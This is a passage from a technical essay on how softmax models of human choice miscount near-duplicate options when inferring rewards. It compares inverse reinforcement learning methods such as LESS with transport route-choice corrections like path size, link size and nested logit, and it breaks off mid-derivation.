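If a hypothesis makes a crowded part of feature space rewarding, its normaliser is large, so it gives each trajectory there a small probability. Crowding also affects how far each demonstration moves the weights during fitting, because the adjustment depends on the gap between demonstrated and predicted features. An observer who starts from zero weights expects a quarter of walks to go left. A left walk exceeds that expectation by 3/4 and a right walk falls short by 1/4, so the left walk moves the weights three times as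 far.

Bobu and colleagues describe this as over-learning from demonstrations in sparse regions and under-learning from those in dense ones. They illustrate it with two sets of simulated demonstrations on a grid with two obstacles, where a robot has to infer how much the demonstrator cares about keeping away from each. For the set in a dense region, the trajectory-level softmax left many explanations plausible, whereas LESS, their method that discounts trajectories resembling many others, identified the true reward with high confidence.

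In the other set, two trajectories pass fairly close to the bottom obstacle and lie in a denser region, while the rest keep away from both obstacles and lie in a very sparse one. LESS split its probability between two explanations, that the demonstrator avoids both obstacles or that they avoid the top one and don't care about the bottom one. The softmax assigned high probability to the first, which was true. Bobu and colleagues point out that this was luck. If the two trajectories near the bottom obstacle had been the ones in the sparse region, the softmax would have assigned equally high probability to a wrong explanation.

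They explain the result by saying that the softmax learns almost nothing from the dense demonstrations and more from the sparse ones. Under Bayes' rule, the effect comes entirely from the normaliser. LESS applies the same discount to a demonstrated trajectory under every hypothesis, so that discount cancels and only the discounts on the alternatives change the posterior. As with the factor of 1.60, the normalisers shift the odds equally for every demonstration, and the shift compounds as demonstrations accumulate. The two sets are hand-picked cases from a toy world, so they help explain the mechanism but provide little evidence about how often density misleads an observer in practice.

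### Goal or noise?

Whether behaviour seems to have a goal at all can depend on what the observer means by "random". After a walk on the left, "prefers left" has a likelihood of 0.475. A walker who picks one of the four paths at random takes the left one with probability 0.25, so the walk favours the goal explanation by 1.9 to 1. A walker who picks a side at random goes left with probability 0.5, so the walk slightly favours the random explanation.

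The table gives the odds in favour of the matching goal over noise. The matching goal is "prefers left" after the left path and "prefers right" after a right path. Where an explanation is modelled by counting sides, the right side's probability is divided equally among its three paths.

| How the explanations count | After the left path | After one right path |
|---|---|---|
| Both count paths | 1.90 | 1.19 |
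| Both count sides | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Goal counts paths, noise counts sides | 0.95 | 1.78 |
| Goal counts sides, noise counts paths | 2.92 | 0.97 |

Both explanations therefore need the same base measure. Otherwise the comparison mixes evidence about goals with the difference between the base measures. A shared base measure isn't enough to remove the distortion, though. In the first row, both explanations count paths, and a leftward walk is still much better evidence of a goal than a rightward one.

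Mismatched base measures are easy to introduce by accident. On the six-by-six grid, suppose the goal explanation is a trajectory-level softmax that assigns equal value to all 252 shortest paths. Suppose the noise explanation is a walker who tosses a coin wherever two directions lead towards the goal, which gives the same probabilities as the action-level softmax. Neither explanation includes any preference among these paths, but a path along two edges favours noise by nearly 8 to 1, and a staircase through the middle favours the goal by 2 to 1.

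Assuming a more rational walker does not remove the distortion either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) derives the posterior as β goes to infinity. A reward function keeps its full prior weight if it makes the observed choice the unique best option, but if several options tie for best, its weight is divided by the number of tied options. Seeing a perfectly rational walker take the left path therefore favours "prefers left" over complete indifference by 4 to 1, while seeing the walker take a right path favours "prefers right" over indifference by only 4 to 3. Counting sides instead of paths gives 2 to 1 in both cases.

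### When the count drops out

Counting the paths separately does not distort the comparison between two hypotheses if it multiplies both normalisers by the same factor. For example, if the table has three paths on each side, either walk again gives a posterior of 0.73.

The problem also disappears when someone explicitly chooses between two options. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of human feedback as softmax choices and identify the options in each case. If a robot shows someone the left path and one right path and asks which is better, the normaliser has two terms and leaves out the other two right paths. The result is 0.73 whichever path the person picks. With a demonstration, the options are implicitly all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may get this set wrong.

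Other kinds of feedback fall in between. Switching a robot off is a choice between two options, off or on. For a spoken instruction such as "avoid the rug", Jeon and colleagues use the average reward of the trajectories that fit the instruction. Because this is an average and not a sum, an instruction doesn't become more probable just because more trajectories fit it, although several phrasings of one instruction could still count as duplicates. Ghosal and colleagues model an emergency stop as a choice among all the time steps at which the person could have pressed the button. If the robot stands still for the last ten steps, those ten options are nearly identical, and their number again affects the inferred intent.

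Pairwise comparisons are safe from near-duplicates only when considered one at a time. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicates to the data can significantly change the reward that the standard method learns from many pairwise comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) links this sensitivity to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against all the others.

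When people disagree, adding copies of an option can change which option ranks first. Suppose 60% of people prefer B to A, 90% prefer A to C, and 55% prefer B to C. If every pair comes up equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%, so A ranks first. If we add two copies of B, which tie with B and with each other, A's average falls to 52.5% and B's to 53.75%. B then overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that resemble many others, and prove that this makes the learned reward robust to such copies.

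### How far can a modelling error move the reward?

Mishandling near-duplicates is one of many ways a model of human choice can be wrong. Two groups of researchers have studied in general how much a small error in such a model can distort the inferred reward, and they reach rather different conclusions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that a nearly correct model of human behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a "true" human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction changes the human's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data.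 They consider this too contrived to expect in practice, which seems fair.

Their positive result assumes that the true reward is the only one that best explains the data, and that the log probability of each action curves downwards, by at least some constant c, as the reward parameters vary. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human's behaviour and the model's predictions. The curvature assumption can fail even in simple settings, such as their counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

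The walker satisfies both assumptions. Indifferent people take the left path half the time and each right path a sixth of the time. The softmax with equal rewards predicts a quarter for each path, which gives a divergence of 0.144. If the observer considers values of d from 0 to ln 3, then c is 3/16 and the bound on the squared error is 1.53. The actual squared error is (ln 3)², or 1.21. The theorem therefore rules out an arbitrarily large error here, but it permits one larger than the preference of 1 in the worked example.

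Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in three small gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They also collected games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. As they mixed more of this policy into the assumed model, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank. This result is encouraging, but mixing in the true behaviour is an unusually direct way to improve a model. None of the tests varied the number of similar options.

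Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they ask which mistaken assumptions about behaviour still lead to exactly correct conclusions, given unlimited data. An observer who assumes an action-level softmax still finds the correct optimal policies if the real person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. The people who prefer the right by 1 can violate this condition. If the three right paths separate at the first step, each gets 24% of the walks and the left path gets 27%, so the most common first action is the wrong one. If the right paths share their first step, 73% of people take it and the condition holds. Skalse and Abate give no comparable guarantee for the soft-value model, which can assign high probability to suboptimal actions. It recovers the correct ranking of all policies only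 if the real person differs from it in nothing but the level of randomness.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then allow approximate answers. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. They prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including both softmaxes, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. The simplest case is a very weak preference. At β = 1, someone who prefers left by 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time and someone who prefers right by 0.01 goes left 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the model is enough to confuse the two.

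This is partly because the chosen distance ignores how strong a preference is. Mistaking one nearly indifferent person for another would often do little harm. Skalse and Abate chose it because the ordinary distance, which Hong and colleagues use, can be small between rewards with opposite rankings and large between rewards with the same ranking. They also object that real data rarely determine a unique reward, and that nobody has established how often the curvature assumption holds.

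The clearest disagreement is about the discount factor. Hong and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong discount factor changes predicted behaviour by a proportionally small amount, while Skalse and Abate prove that no difference in discount factors, however small, is safe. Both results are correct because they allow different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues infer a single number in their experiments, such as the reward at the goal. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of states and actions, which allows large differences that hardly show in behaviour. They accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their result if the true reward remains among them. The proportional bound can also be too loose to use. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it only limits the divergence to 500.

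The papers agree more about the effects of a wrong β. Skalse and Abate find that it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β. With little data, however, β also determines how confident the observer becomes, and Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating it does much more damage than underestimating it.

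The error from near-duplicates is systematic and its size is known, (log n)/β in the example, so a better model of choice can reduce it. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly using the default model, which assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, impaired inference far more than biases the observer knew about.

### Options the person never considered

The observer can also have the wrong list of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice its flashy packaging, and never sees that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

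Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four gridworlds with lava. The human chose the best demonstration from one list, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the human's list. Each row below averages 24 cases.

| Robot's list compared with the human's | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
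| Too short | Both | 0.04 |
| Too long | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Both | −0.001 |
| Too long | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually did no harm. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if both orders are equally likely and the human would choose the same demonstration from either list. In the last row, the human's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of the true reward, and the largest regret was 24.7.

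In a fifth gridworld, the simulated human had a more realistic bias. It considered only paths that end at the goal, and so had to cross some lava. The robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67. In a driving scenario from *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), no setting of the fitted rewards, inverse temperature, random choice rate and discount factor adequately captured a simulated driver with limited attention.

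Near-duplicates resemble the second row of the table, because the walker chooses between two sides while the observer lists four paths. But the walker can take any of the four. If the observer deleted two of the right-hand paths, taking either of them would be impossible under the model. The paths therefore have to stay on the list and share their weight, whereas the cheap peanuts should be removed. Extra copies on one side cannot reverse a preference stronger than (log n)/β, but a wrong list can reverse a preference of any strength.

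The low average regret for lists that are too long is weak evidence that near-duplicates are harmless. Freedman and colleagues drew their lists at random, so the additions did not consistently favour one hypothesis, while the three right-hand paths favour "prefers left" on every walk. They suggest making the robot's list too long rather than too short, to reduce the risk of the disastrous result in the last row. But if a modeller lengthens the list by sampling more trajectories, most of the additions will fall where trajectories are already crowded.

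## How do route-choice models correct for overlapping paths?

Transport researchers ran into the near-duplicate problem when they tried to predict which routes drivers take. Most routes between two places in a city share some streets, and a softmax over routes predicts too many drivers where the routes overlap. Researchers have proposed several corrections and fitted some to GPS records of trips.

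### The recursive logit

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, describe a trip as a chain of choices among links, the stretches of road between junctions. At the end of link k, the driver takes the next link a with the highest value of

v(a | k) + V(a) + μ ε(a)

Here v is the utility of the link as far as the modeller can observe it, for example minus its travel time. "Utility" is the transport researchers' word for reward. V(a) is the expected value of the rest of the trip, and ε(a) is a random term for everything the modeller cannot observe. The scale μ sets how much the random terms matter. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the driver's choice at each junction is a softmax with β = 1/μ, and

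V(k) = μ log Σ exp((v(a | k) + V(a))/μ)

This is the soft Bellman equation without discounting or chance. The soft values therefore cancel along a route σ, as Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, also show in their summary of the model:

P(σ) = exp((v(σ) − V(start))/μ)

The recursive logit is thus a softmax over all routes through the network. If the network has loops, there are infinitely many.

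Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model gives the same probabilities as the recursive logit on a road network where the outcome of every turn is certain. Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, note that the recursive logit can be seen as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. The two fields justify the formula differently. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a distribution that matches the observed features and assumes as little else as possible, while the transport model describes drivers who maximise a partly random utility.

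The transport derivation of a softmax over routes assumes that the random parts of the routes' utilities are independent. Overlap violates this assumption. Two routes that share nine tenths of their length also share most of what the modeller has not observed, such as a bad road surface or a pleasant view, so a driver who dislikes one will probably dislike the other.

The recursive logit is also convenient to compute, because the quantities exp(V/μ) solve a system of linear equations and a program can find them exactly without listing any routes. Modellers have to weigh any correction for overlap against the loss of this convenience.

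### Path size

The path-size logit dates from the late 1990s. It keeps the softmax but reduces the weight of each path according to how many other paths use the same links. Knies and colleagues, whose own model appears below, give the formula:

PS(r) = Σ (c_ℓ / c_r) × (1 / N_ℓ)

The sum runs over the links ℓ of path r. The first factor is the link's share of the path's total cost or length, and N_ℓ is the number of paths on the modeller's list that use the link. A path that shares nothing has a path size of 1. The probability of a path is then

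P(r) ∝ PS(r)^α exp(β R(r))

where modellers estimate α from data or set it to 1.

In the network with three equally good paths from A to B, let θ be the unshared fraction of the two overlapping paths. The direct path has path size 1. Each of the others shares a fraction 1 − θ of its length with one other path, so its path size is (1 − θ)/2 + θ, or (1 + θ)/2. With α = 1, the direct path's probability is

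1 / (1 + 2 × (1 + θ)/2) = 1/(2 + θ)

The direct path's probability falls from 1/2 when the other two paths overlap almost completely to 1/3 when they share nothing. With θ = 0.2, the direct path gets 0.45 and the others get 0.27 each. The order of the links does not matter, so the trip back from B has the same probabilities, which is not the case with the action-level softmax.

The factor PS(r)^α acts as a base measure. When α = 1, each of n identical paths has weight 1/n, so together they count as one option, which resolves the red bus/blue bus problem.

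The formula counts every path on the list equally in N_ℓ, even if nobody would take it. Suppose that with θ = 0.2, the last stretch of path 2 becomes so slow that drivers abandon it. They now choose between two separate and equally good routes. But path 2 is still on the list, so path 1 still has a path size of 0.6, and the direct path gets 1/1.6, or 0.63. *Path Size Logit route choice models* (Duncan, Watling and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by replacing the count N_ℓ with the sum of P(r′)/P(r) over the paths r′ that use the link. An unused path then contributes nothing, and the direct path gets 1/2 again. The probabilities now appear on both sides of the equation, so a program has to solve for them iteratively. *Identification of local detouredness and correlation effects in a bounded route choice model* takes a related approach, correcting only for overlap among the routes that a driver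 might use.

The path-size correction also works only when paths share links. The walker's three paths on the right of the table might run a few centimetres apart without sharing any point. Each would then have a path size of 1, and the model would again predict that the walker goes left only a quarter of the time.

### Link size

In a network with loops, infinitely many paths use each link, so N_ℓ is infinite. Modellers who use path size therefore first generate a list of plausible routes. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, warn that the estimated preferences can change significantly when paths are added to or removed from this list.

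Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström proposed link size to correct for overlap without a list of routes. The modeller runs a plain recursive logit with rough preset weights and records the expected flow on each link, meaning the expected number of times a traveller between a given origin and destination uses it. The modeller then adds this flow to the utility as another feature. A negative coefficient makes links shared by many routes less attractive. Because the feature is a sum over links, the step-by-step computation still works, but the modeller has to recalculate the flows for every pair of origin and destination.

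On the three-path network, the plain model puts a flow of 2/3 on the shared road and 1/3 on each other link. The flows add up to 1 along each overlapping path and to 1/3 along the direct one. With a coefficient of −0.227 on these sums, an estimate from real trips discussed below, the direct path's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.37. The size of this correction depends on how the map divides roads into links, not on the length of the shared road. If the direct road is drawn as two links, its flows add up to 2/3 and its probability rises only to 0.35.

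### Nested logit

Path size and link size adjust the utilities and leave the random terms independent. The nested logit instead groups similar options into nests and lets the random terms vary less within a nest than between nests.

Suppose the scale is 1 at A and μ_b at the fork where paths 1 and 2 separate. If the two branches are short or very similar, a driver's unobserved reasons for preferring one of them should be weak, so μ_b should be small. Two equally good branches then raise the value of the shared road by μ_b log 2, compared with log 2 in the plain model, and the direct path's probability is

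1/(1 + 2^μ_b)

This is 1/3 for μ_b = 1 and approaches 1/2 as μ_b approaches 0. The formula doesn't contain θ. The modeller has to either estimate μ_b or choose a value that reflects the overlap.

Mai and colleagues build this idea into the recursive logit by giving every link k its own scale μ_k. The log probability of a route becomes

log P(σ) = Σ (1/μ_k) [v(a | k) + V(a) − V(k)]

where a is the link that follows k. The value of each intermediate link still appears twice, but now divided by two different scales, so the terms no longer cancel. Other routes affect those values and hence the odds between any two routes. Discounting breaks IIA over trajectories in the same way, but the nested model lets the modeller decide where this happens.

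In one of their examples, two junctions have three onward roads each and scales of 0.5 and 0.8. If the best road at the first junction closes, the other two paths through that junction become 151% more likely and the three paths through the second junction become 93% more likely. A plain softmax would make all five 81% more likely. IIA still holds within each nest, so the model would mispredict if two of the three roads at one junction were more like each other than like the third.

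Allowing the scales to differ makes the equations for the values nonlinear. Mai and colleagues solve them by repeated substitution, starting from the plain model's solution. On the trip back from B, the nested recursive logit gives each path a probability of 1/3 whatever the scales are, a limitation it shares with other step-by-step models.

### Choice aversion

Knies and colleagues leave the random terms alone and subtract a penalty for each junction with several onward links:

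V = log Σ exp(V(a)) − κ log n

Here μ is 1, n is the number of onward links, and κ measures how much drivers dislike having to choose. With κ = 0, this is the plain recursive logit. In general, n equally good links add (1 − κ) log n to the value of a junction, so the direct path on the three-path network gets

1/(1 + 2^(1−κ))

At κ = 1, the direct path's probability is 1/2, whatever the amount of overlap. The penalty then divides the weight of each action by the number of actions, so the model uses the uniform base measure over actions. Values of κ between 0 and 1 apply this correction partially, while values above 1 give the direct path a probability greater than 1/2.

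It makes sense for θ to drop out if a driver at A picks only a direction and decides the rest of the route later. In that case, 1/2 is right even if the shared road is short, and the modeller needs no list of routes or measure of similarity. If the driver compares complete routes, the penalty has the same weaknesses as the uniform base measure, including on the trip back from B. It then corrects for overlap only if the number of onward links happens to reflect how similar the paths are.

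It also reacts strongly to useless roads. Suppose two equally good routes lead from A to B, so each has probability 1/2. Someone then adds a side road near the end of one route that is worse by 3 units of utility. With κ = 1, the combined weight of that route with and without the side road falls from 1 to (1 + e⁻³)/2, or 0.52, and the other route's probability rises to 0.66. Almost nobody takes the side road, but adding it reduces the route's share of users by nearly a third. In the nested logit with μ_b = 0.2, the same side road barely changes the probabilities.

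Knies and colleagues regard such effects as a distinctive prediction of the choice-aversion model, because they violate regularity, the principle that removing an option never makes another one less likely. In their version of the network with two junctions and three roads at each, closing the second-best road at one junction makes all three paths through the other junction 8% less likely when κ = 1. People sometimes violate regularity, as in Simonson and Tversky's experiment, where adding an inferior pen made people choose the nice pen more often. But the model predicts the opposite effect there, since an inferior option makes its neighbours less popular in the model.

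### Perturbed utility

Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen (2021), in *A perturbed utility route choice model*, let the overlap itself determine how drivers substitute one route for another. They treat the trips from one origin to one destination as a flow through the whole network. The predicted flow x maximises

Σ u_ℓ x_ℓ − Σ F_ℓ(x_ℓ)

subject to the condition that whatever flows into a junction also flows out. Here u_ℓ is the utility of link ℓ, and F_ℓ is a penalty that grows faster and faster as flow concentrates on the link. The plain softmax solves a similar problem in which the spreading term is the entropy over paths. Replacing it with a penalty on links means that the number of paths no longer matters in itself.

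For example, suppose that an extra unit of flow on a link costs its length times log(1 + x). If the three paths are equally good, their penalties per extra unit of flow must also be equal. With probability p on the direct path, this requires

log(1 + p) = (1 − θ) log(1 + (1 − p)) + θ log(1 + (1 − p)/2)

The solution is p = 1/2 when θ = 0 and p = 1/3 when θ = 1. When θ = 0.2, p is 0.47, close to the 0.45 that path size gives. Because the penalty is proportional to length, the result stays the same if a road is split into two links or the trip is reversed.

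With this penalty, the model can also assign zero flow to bad routes. If two routes don't overlap, the worse one gets no traffic once it falls short by more than log 2, or 0.69. This prevents countless absurd detours from together attracting many drivers. But zero flow is awkward for inferring one person's reward, because a single trip on a zero-flow route has zero likelihood and so rules out the hypothesized reward. The model suits data with many trips between the same places.

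### What happens when a road closes

Closing a path tests whether these models relax IIA. For θ = 0.2, the table gives the direct path's predicted probability with all three paths open, with path 2 closed, and for the return trip with all paths open.

| Model | All open | Path 2 closed | Return trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Path size, old values kept | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
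| Path size, recalculated | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Nested recursive logit, μ_b = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Choice aversion, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Perturbed utility, penalty as above | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

When path 2 closes, most of its drivers should switch to path 1, which is nearly the same route. If the modeller keeps the old path-size values, the model instead raises the shares of both remaining paths by the same proportion, as IIA requires, and assigns too many drivers to the direct path. Mai and colleagues therefore say that path size and link size retain IIA unless the modeller updates them. Knies and colleagues count path-size models among those that violate IIA. Both descriptions are accurate, because the formula is a softmax with fixed utilities for a given list of paths, but the utilities change with the list if the modeller recalculates the path sizes.

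Choice aversion, like recalculated path size, needs updating when the set of available routes changes. The nested and perturbed models do not, because they already account for other routes when computing probabilities.

The distinction hardly matters for reward inference on an unchanging map, because the observer needs probabilities only for the paths that exist, and path size can correct those. It matters when someone uses the inferred reward to predict behaviour after the options change.

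### Evidence from Borlänge

Much of the evidence comes from one set of GPS records, covering 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge on a network of 3,077 junctions and 7,459 links. Mai and colleagues fitted four models that all included travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link, which penalises routes with many crossings. They also fitted the models to a random 80% of the trips and tested them on the rest, repeating this 40 times. The error is the average negative log probability of a held-out trip across the 40 splits.

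| Model | Log-likelihood, all trips | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6,303.9 | 3.392 |
| Nested recursive logit | −6,187.9 | 3.336 |
| Recursive logit with link size | −6,045.6 | 3.252 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | −5,952.0 | 3.204 |

Adding link size alone raises the typical probability the model assigns to a held-out trip by about 15%, adding the nested structure alone raises it by about 6%, and adding both raises it by 21%. The estimated coefficient of link size is −0.227, with a standard error of 0.013, so drivers used heavily shared links less than the plain model predicted, as the near-duplicate argument implies.

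The ranking also shows that such tests provide little evidence about IIA. The recursive logit with link size satisfies IIA as long as the flows stay fixed, but it predicts better than the nested model, which relaxes IIA. On a fixed map, a model with well-adjusted utilities can predict as well as one with more realistic substitution.

In *Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks*, Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) used Borlänge data to test a model that defines overlap by a simplified network of the main roads drivers can easily identify. Routes that use the same main road share a random term. With path size added, this model fitted significantly better than path size alone or a plain softmax. The similarity drivers perceive between two routes may therefore differ from the length the routes share.

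The results for choice aversion are weaker. Knies and colleagues estimated κ in Borlänge at 0.199 without link size and 0.624 with it, both clearly different from zero. On the three-path network, these values would give the direct path probabilities of 0.36 and 0.44. But adding the penalty to the plain model barely improved the fit, from 5.648 to 5.627, while adding link size improved it to 4.874. These figures appear to be the average negative log probability per trip. On held-out trips, the two corrections performed similarly. Choice aversion took 86 seconds to estimate, while link size took over an hour.

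A positive κ may also reflect junctions with many exits being slower to cross or involving more awkward turns, so it is not clear evidence that drivers dislike choosing. Knies and colleagues left out the turn features that matter a great deal in Mai and colleagues' estimates. The penalty for each link shrank from 1.16 to 0.94 when κ entered the model, and to 0.57 when link size was included too, which suggests that κ and the link penalty partly measure the same thing. The numerical results also need some caution, because the fitting procedure probably stopped before it reached the best solution. The model with both corrections fitted worse (4.978) than the one with link size alone, although setting κ to zero would have given the same fit.

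### Can route data test IIA?

Mai and colleagues also test IIA formally. If all links have the same scale, the nested recursive logit reduces to the plain recursive logit and IIA holds. They make the logarithm of a link's scale depend on its travel time, its link size and its number of onward links. A likelihood-ratio test rejects the hypothesis that all three coefficients are zero, with a statistic of 232 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰. When the utilities in both models include link size, the statistic is still 187.

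This is strong evidence against equal scales, but only indirect evidence about near-duplicates. The scales could differ because drivers choose more consistently at some junctions than at others, for reasons unrelated to overlap, and the estimates make this plausible. Overlapping paths lose weight only if the scale falls from one link to the next, as it does at the fork in the three-path network. If the scale rises, they get more weight than in the plain softmax. In the model with link size, the log ratios between successive scales were spread almost symmetrically around zero, and the average ratio was 1.03. The nested structure therefore seems to have increased the weight of overlapping paths about as often as it reduced it, perhaps because link size already accounted for much of the effect of overlap.

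A more direct test would follow drivers before and after a road closes. Under IIA, all the remaining routes should gain in the same proportion, whereas under the near-duplicate argument, the routes most similar to the closed one should gain most. The Borlänge data are poorly suited to this test because they average only 1.3 trips for each of 1,420 pairs of origin and destination. They rarely show how drivers divide among the routes between two places, let alone how that division changes. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen had 1,337,096 trips around Copenhagen between 8,046 pairs of places, or about 166 trips per pair. Data on that scale could support the test if some of the roads closed for part of the period.

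### Excluding paths and learning corrections

In 2025, Tran and colleagues modified the recursive logit to exclude every path whose accumulated cost exceeds a limit, such as a deadline or the charge in an electric car's battery. Whether a driver may take a link then depends on the cost accumulated so far, so they add that cost to the state. They prove that the resulting model is a softmax over only the feasible paths, and that its equations have a unique solution when costs are positive and discrete.

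This limits the problems caused by loops but does not correct for overlap, since IIA still holds among the feasible paths. For the driver who could circle one of three blocks at a cost of 1.2 each before leaving a junction, the plain model put the probability of leaving directly below 10%. If the budget allows at most one loop, that probability rises to 1/(1 + 3e^−1.2), or 53%. The normaliser is also finite for any cost per block. In Tran and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real networks, estimation was more stable with the constrained model, especially on networks with many loops.

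Ma and Seo use a neural network to learn how routes affect one another. The utility of each turn is a conventional weighted sum of features plus a correction that depends on the utilities of other turns. In their simpler model, only turns at the same junction affect the correction. Their other model uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of the map, so turns elsewhere can affect the correction too.

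Ma and Seo illustrate the difference with four equally good paths, the first three of which overlap heavily. The recursive logit with link size gives these three 19%, 14% and 19%, and the fourth path 48%. They then invent data in which the third path closes and most of its users move to the first two, which rise to 25% and 24%, while the fourth rises only to 51%. Under IIA, with the old link sizes, the fourth path would have risen to 59%. The graph model reproduces the invented data exactly. The simpler model can't, because the closure doesn't affect any junction on the first or fourth path, so the model keeps the odds between those two unchanged. The example shows that the graph model can represent such substitution, but not that drivers behave this way.

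They also fitted the models to 547,222 trips over five weekdays on a simplified network of Tokyo's main roads, using three days for training, one for validation and one for testing.

| Model | Parameters | Average probability of the observed route |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 4 | 0.526 |
| With link size | 5 | 0.547 |
| Nested recursive logit | 7 | 0.557 |
| Neural correction within junctions | 7,158 | 0.756 |
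| Neural correction across the network | 77,569 | 0.761 |

The link-size coefficient was again negative, at −0.172. The neural models predict far better than the others, but nearly all of the improvement comes from corrections within junctions. Letting distant turns interact, which the invented closure required, adds only half a percentage point. The simpler neural model has thousands of parameters, so it can learn the peculiarities of individual junctions. This probably explains more of its success than any better treatment of overlapping routes.

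Better prediction did not make the drivers' preferences easier to interpret, either. In the plain model, the coefficient for faster roads was 0.087, indicating a preference for them. In both neural models, it was slightly negative and not significantly different from zero at the 1% level, because the learned correction accounted for part of what the feature had explained. When Ma and Seo penalised large corrections, the coefficient became positive again, but the predictions got worse.

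## How does LESS discount similar trajectories, and does it predict people better?

Path size cannot correct for similar paths that share no links. Bobu and colleagues designed LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") for such cases. It compares trajectories by their features and divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to the available trajectories. They derived LESS from the attribute rule, which Gul and colleagues had proposed in economics to solve the duplicates problem.

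### The attribute rule

The attribute rule treats each option as a bundle of attributes. The chooser first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, from all the attributes that at least one available option has. They then pick an option that has this attribute. The probability of option o is

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] × [η(x, o) / Σ η(x, o′)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option o. The value w(x) measures how desirable an attribute is, and the intensity η(x, o) measures how strongly option o has it.

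Gul and colleagues apply the rule to a commuter choosing between a train and three buses of different colours. The buses share one attribute with value 3, and the train has another with value 2. If only one bus runs, the commuter takes it with probability 3/5. If all three run, the bus attribute still has probability 3/5, so each bus gets 1/5 and the train gets 2/5. The train is then more likely to be chosen than any single bus, although it would be less likely to be chosen if only one bus ran. If no two options share an attribute, the rule reduces to Luce's.

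When the options are varied enough, a choice rule is an attribute rule exactly when it meets two conditions. Adding a duplicate must not change the odds among options that have nothing in common with it, and a weakened form of Luce's independence condition must hold for options that do not overlap. Every attribute rule is also a random-utility rule, so it gives the same choice probabilities as drawing a ranking of all the options at random and taking the highest-ranked one available. It therefore satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option never makes another one more likely to be chosen. *The Luce model with replicas* proposes a simpler rule for duplicates that also satisfies regularity.

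The rule also applies to decisions made in stages. A junction then has the attributes of the outcomes reachable from it, and postponing a choice among some outcomes does not change the probability of the others. On the three-path network, a driver who regards paths 1 and 2 as duplicates takes path 3 half the time in either direction between A and B. A driver who regards all three as distinct takes each a third of the time. Unlike in an action-level softmax, these probabilities do not depend on the position of the fork.

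When a choice is made in stages, removing a chance to pick an option can still make that option more likely. Suppose someone can pick s or t now, or wait for a second chance and, if they wait again, a third. If s and t are equally valuable, the person ends up with s with probability 1/2. Removing s from the third chance raises that probability to 13/24, because the person has less reason to put off picking s.

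### From attributes to trajectories

To apply the rule to movement, Bobu and colleagues treat the feature vector Φ(ξ) as the attribute of a trajectory and exp(R) as its value, with β absorbed into the reward. Each trajectory then has a single attribute. If n(ξ) trajectories have exactly the same features as ξ, the rule becomes

P(ξ) = [exp(R(ξ)) / Σ exp(R(x))] × 1/n(ξ)

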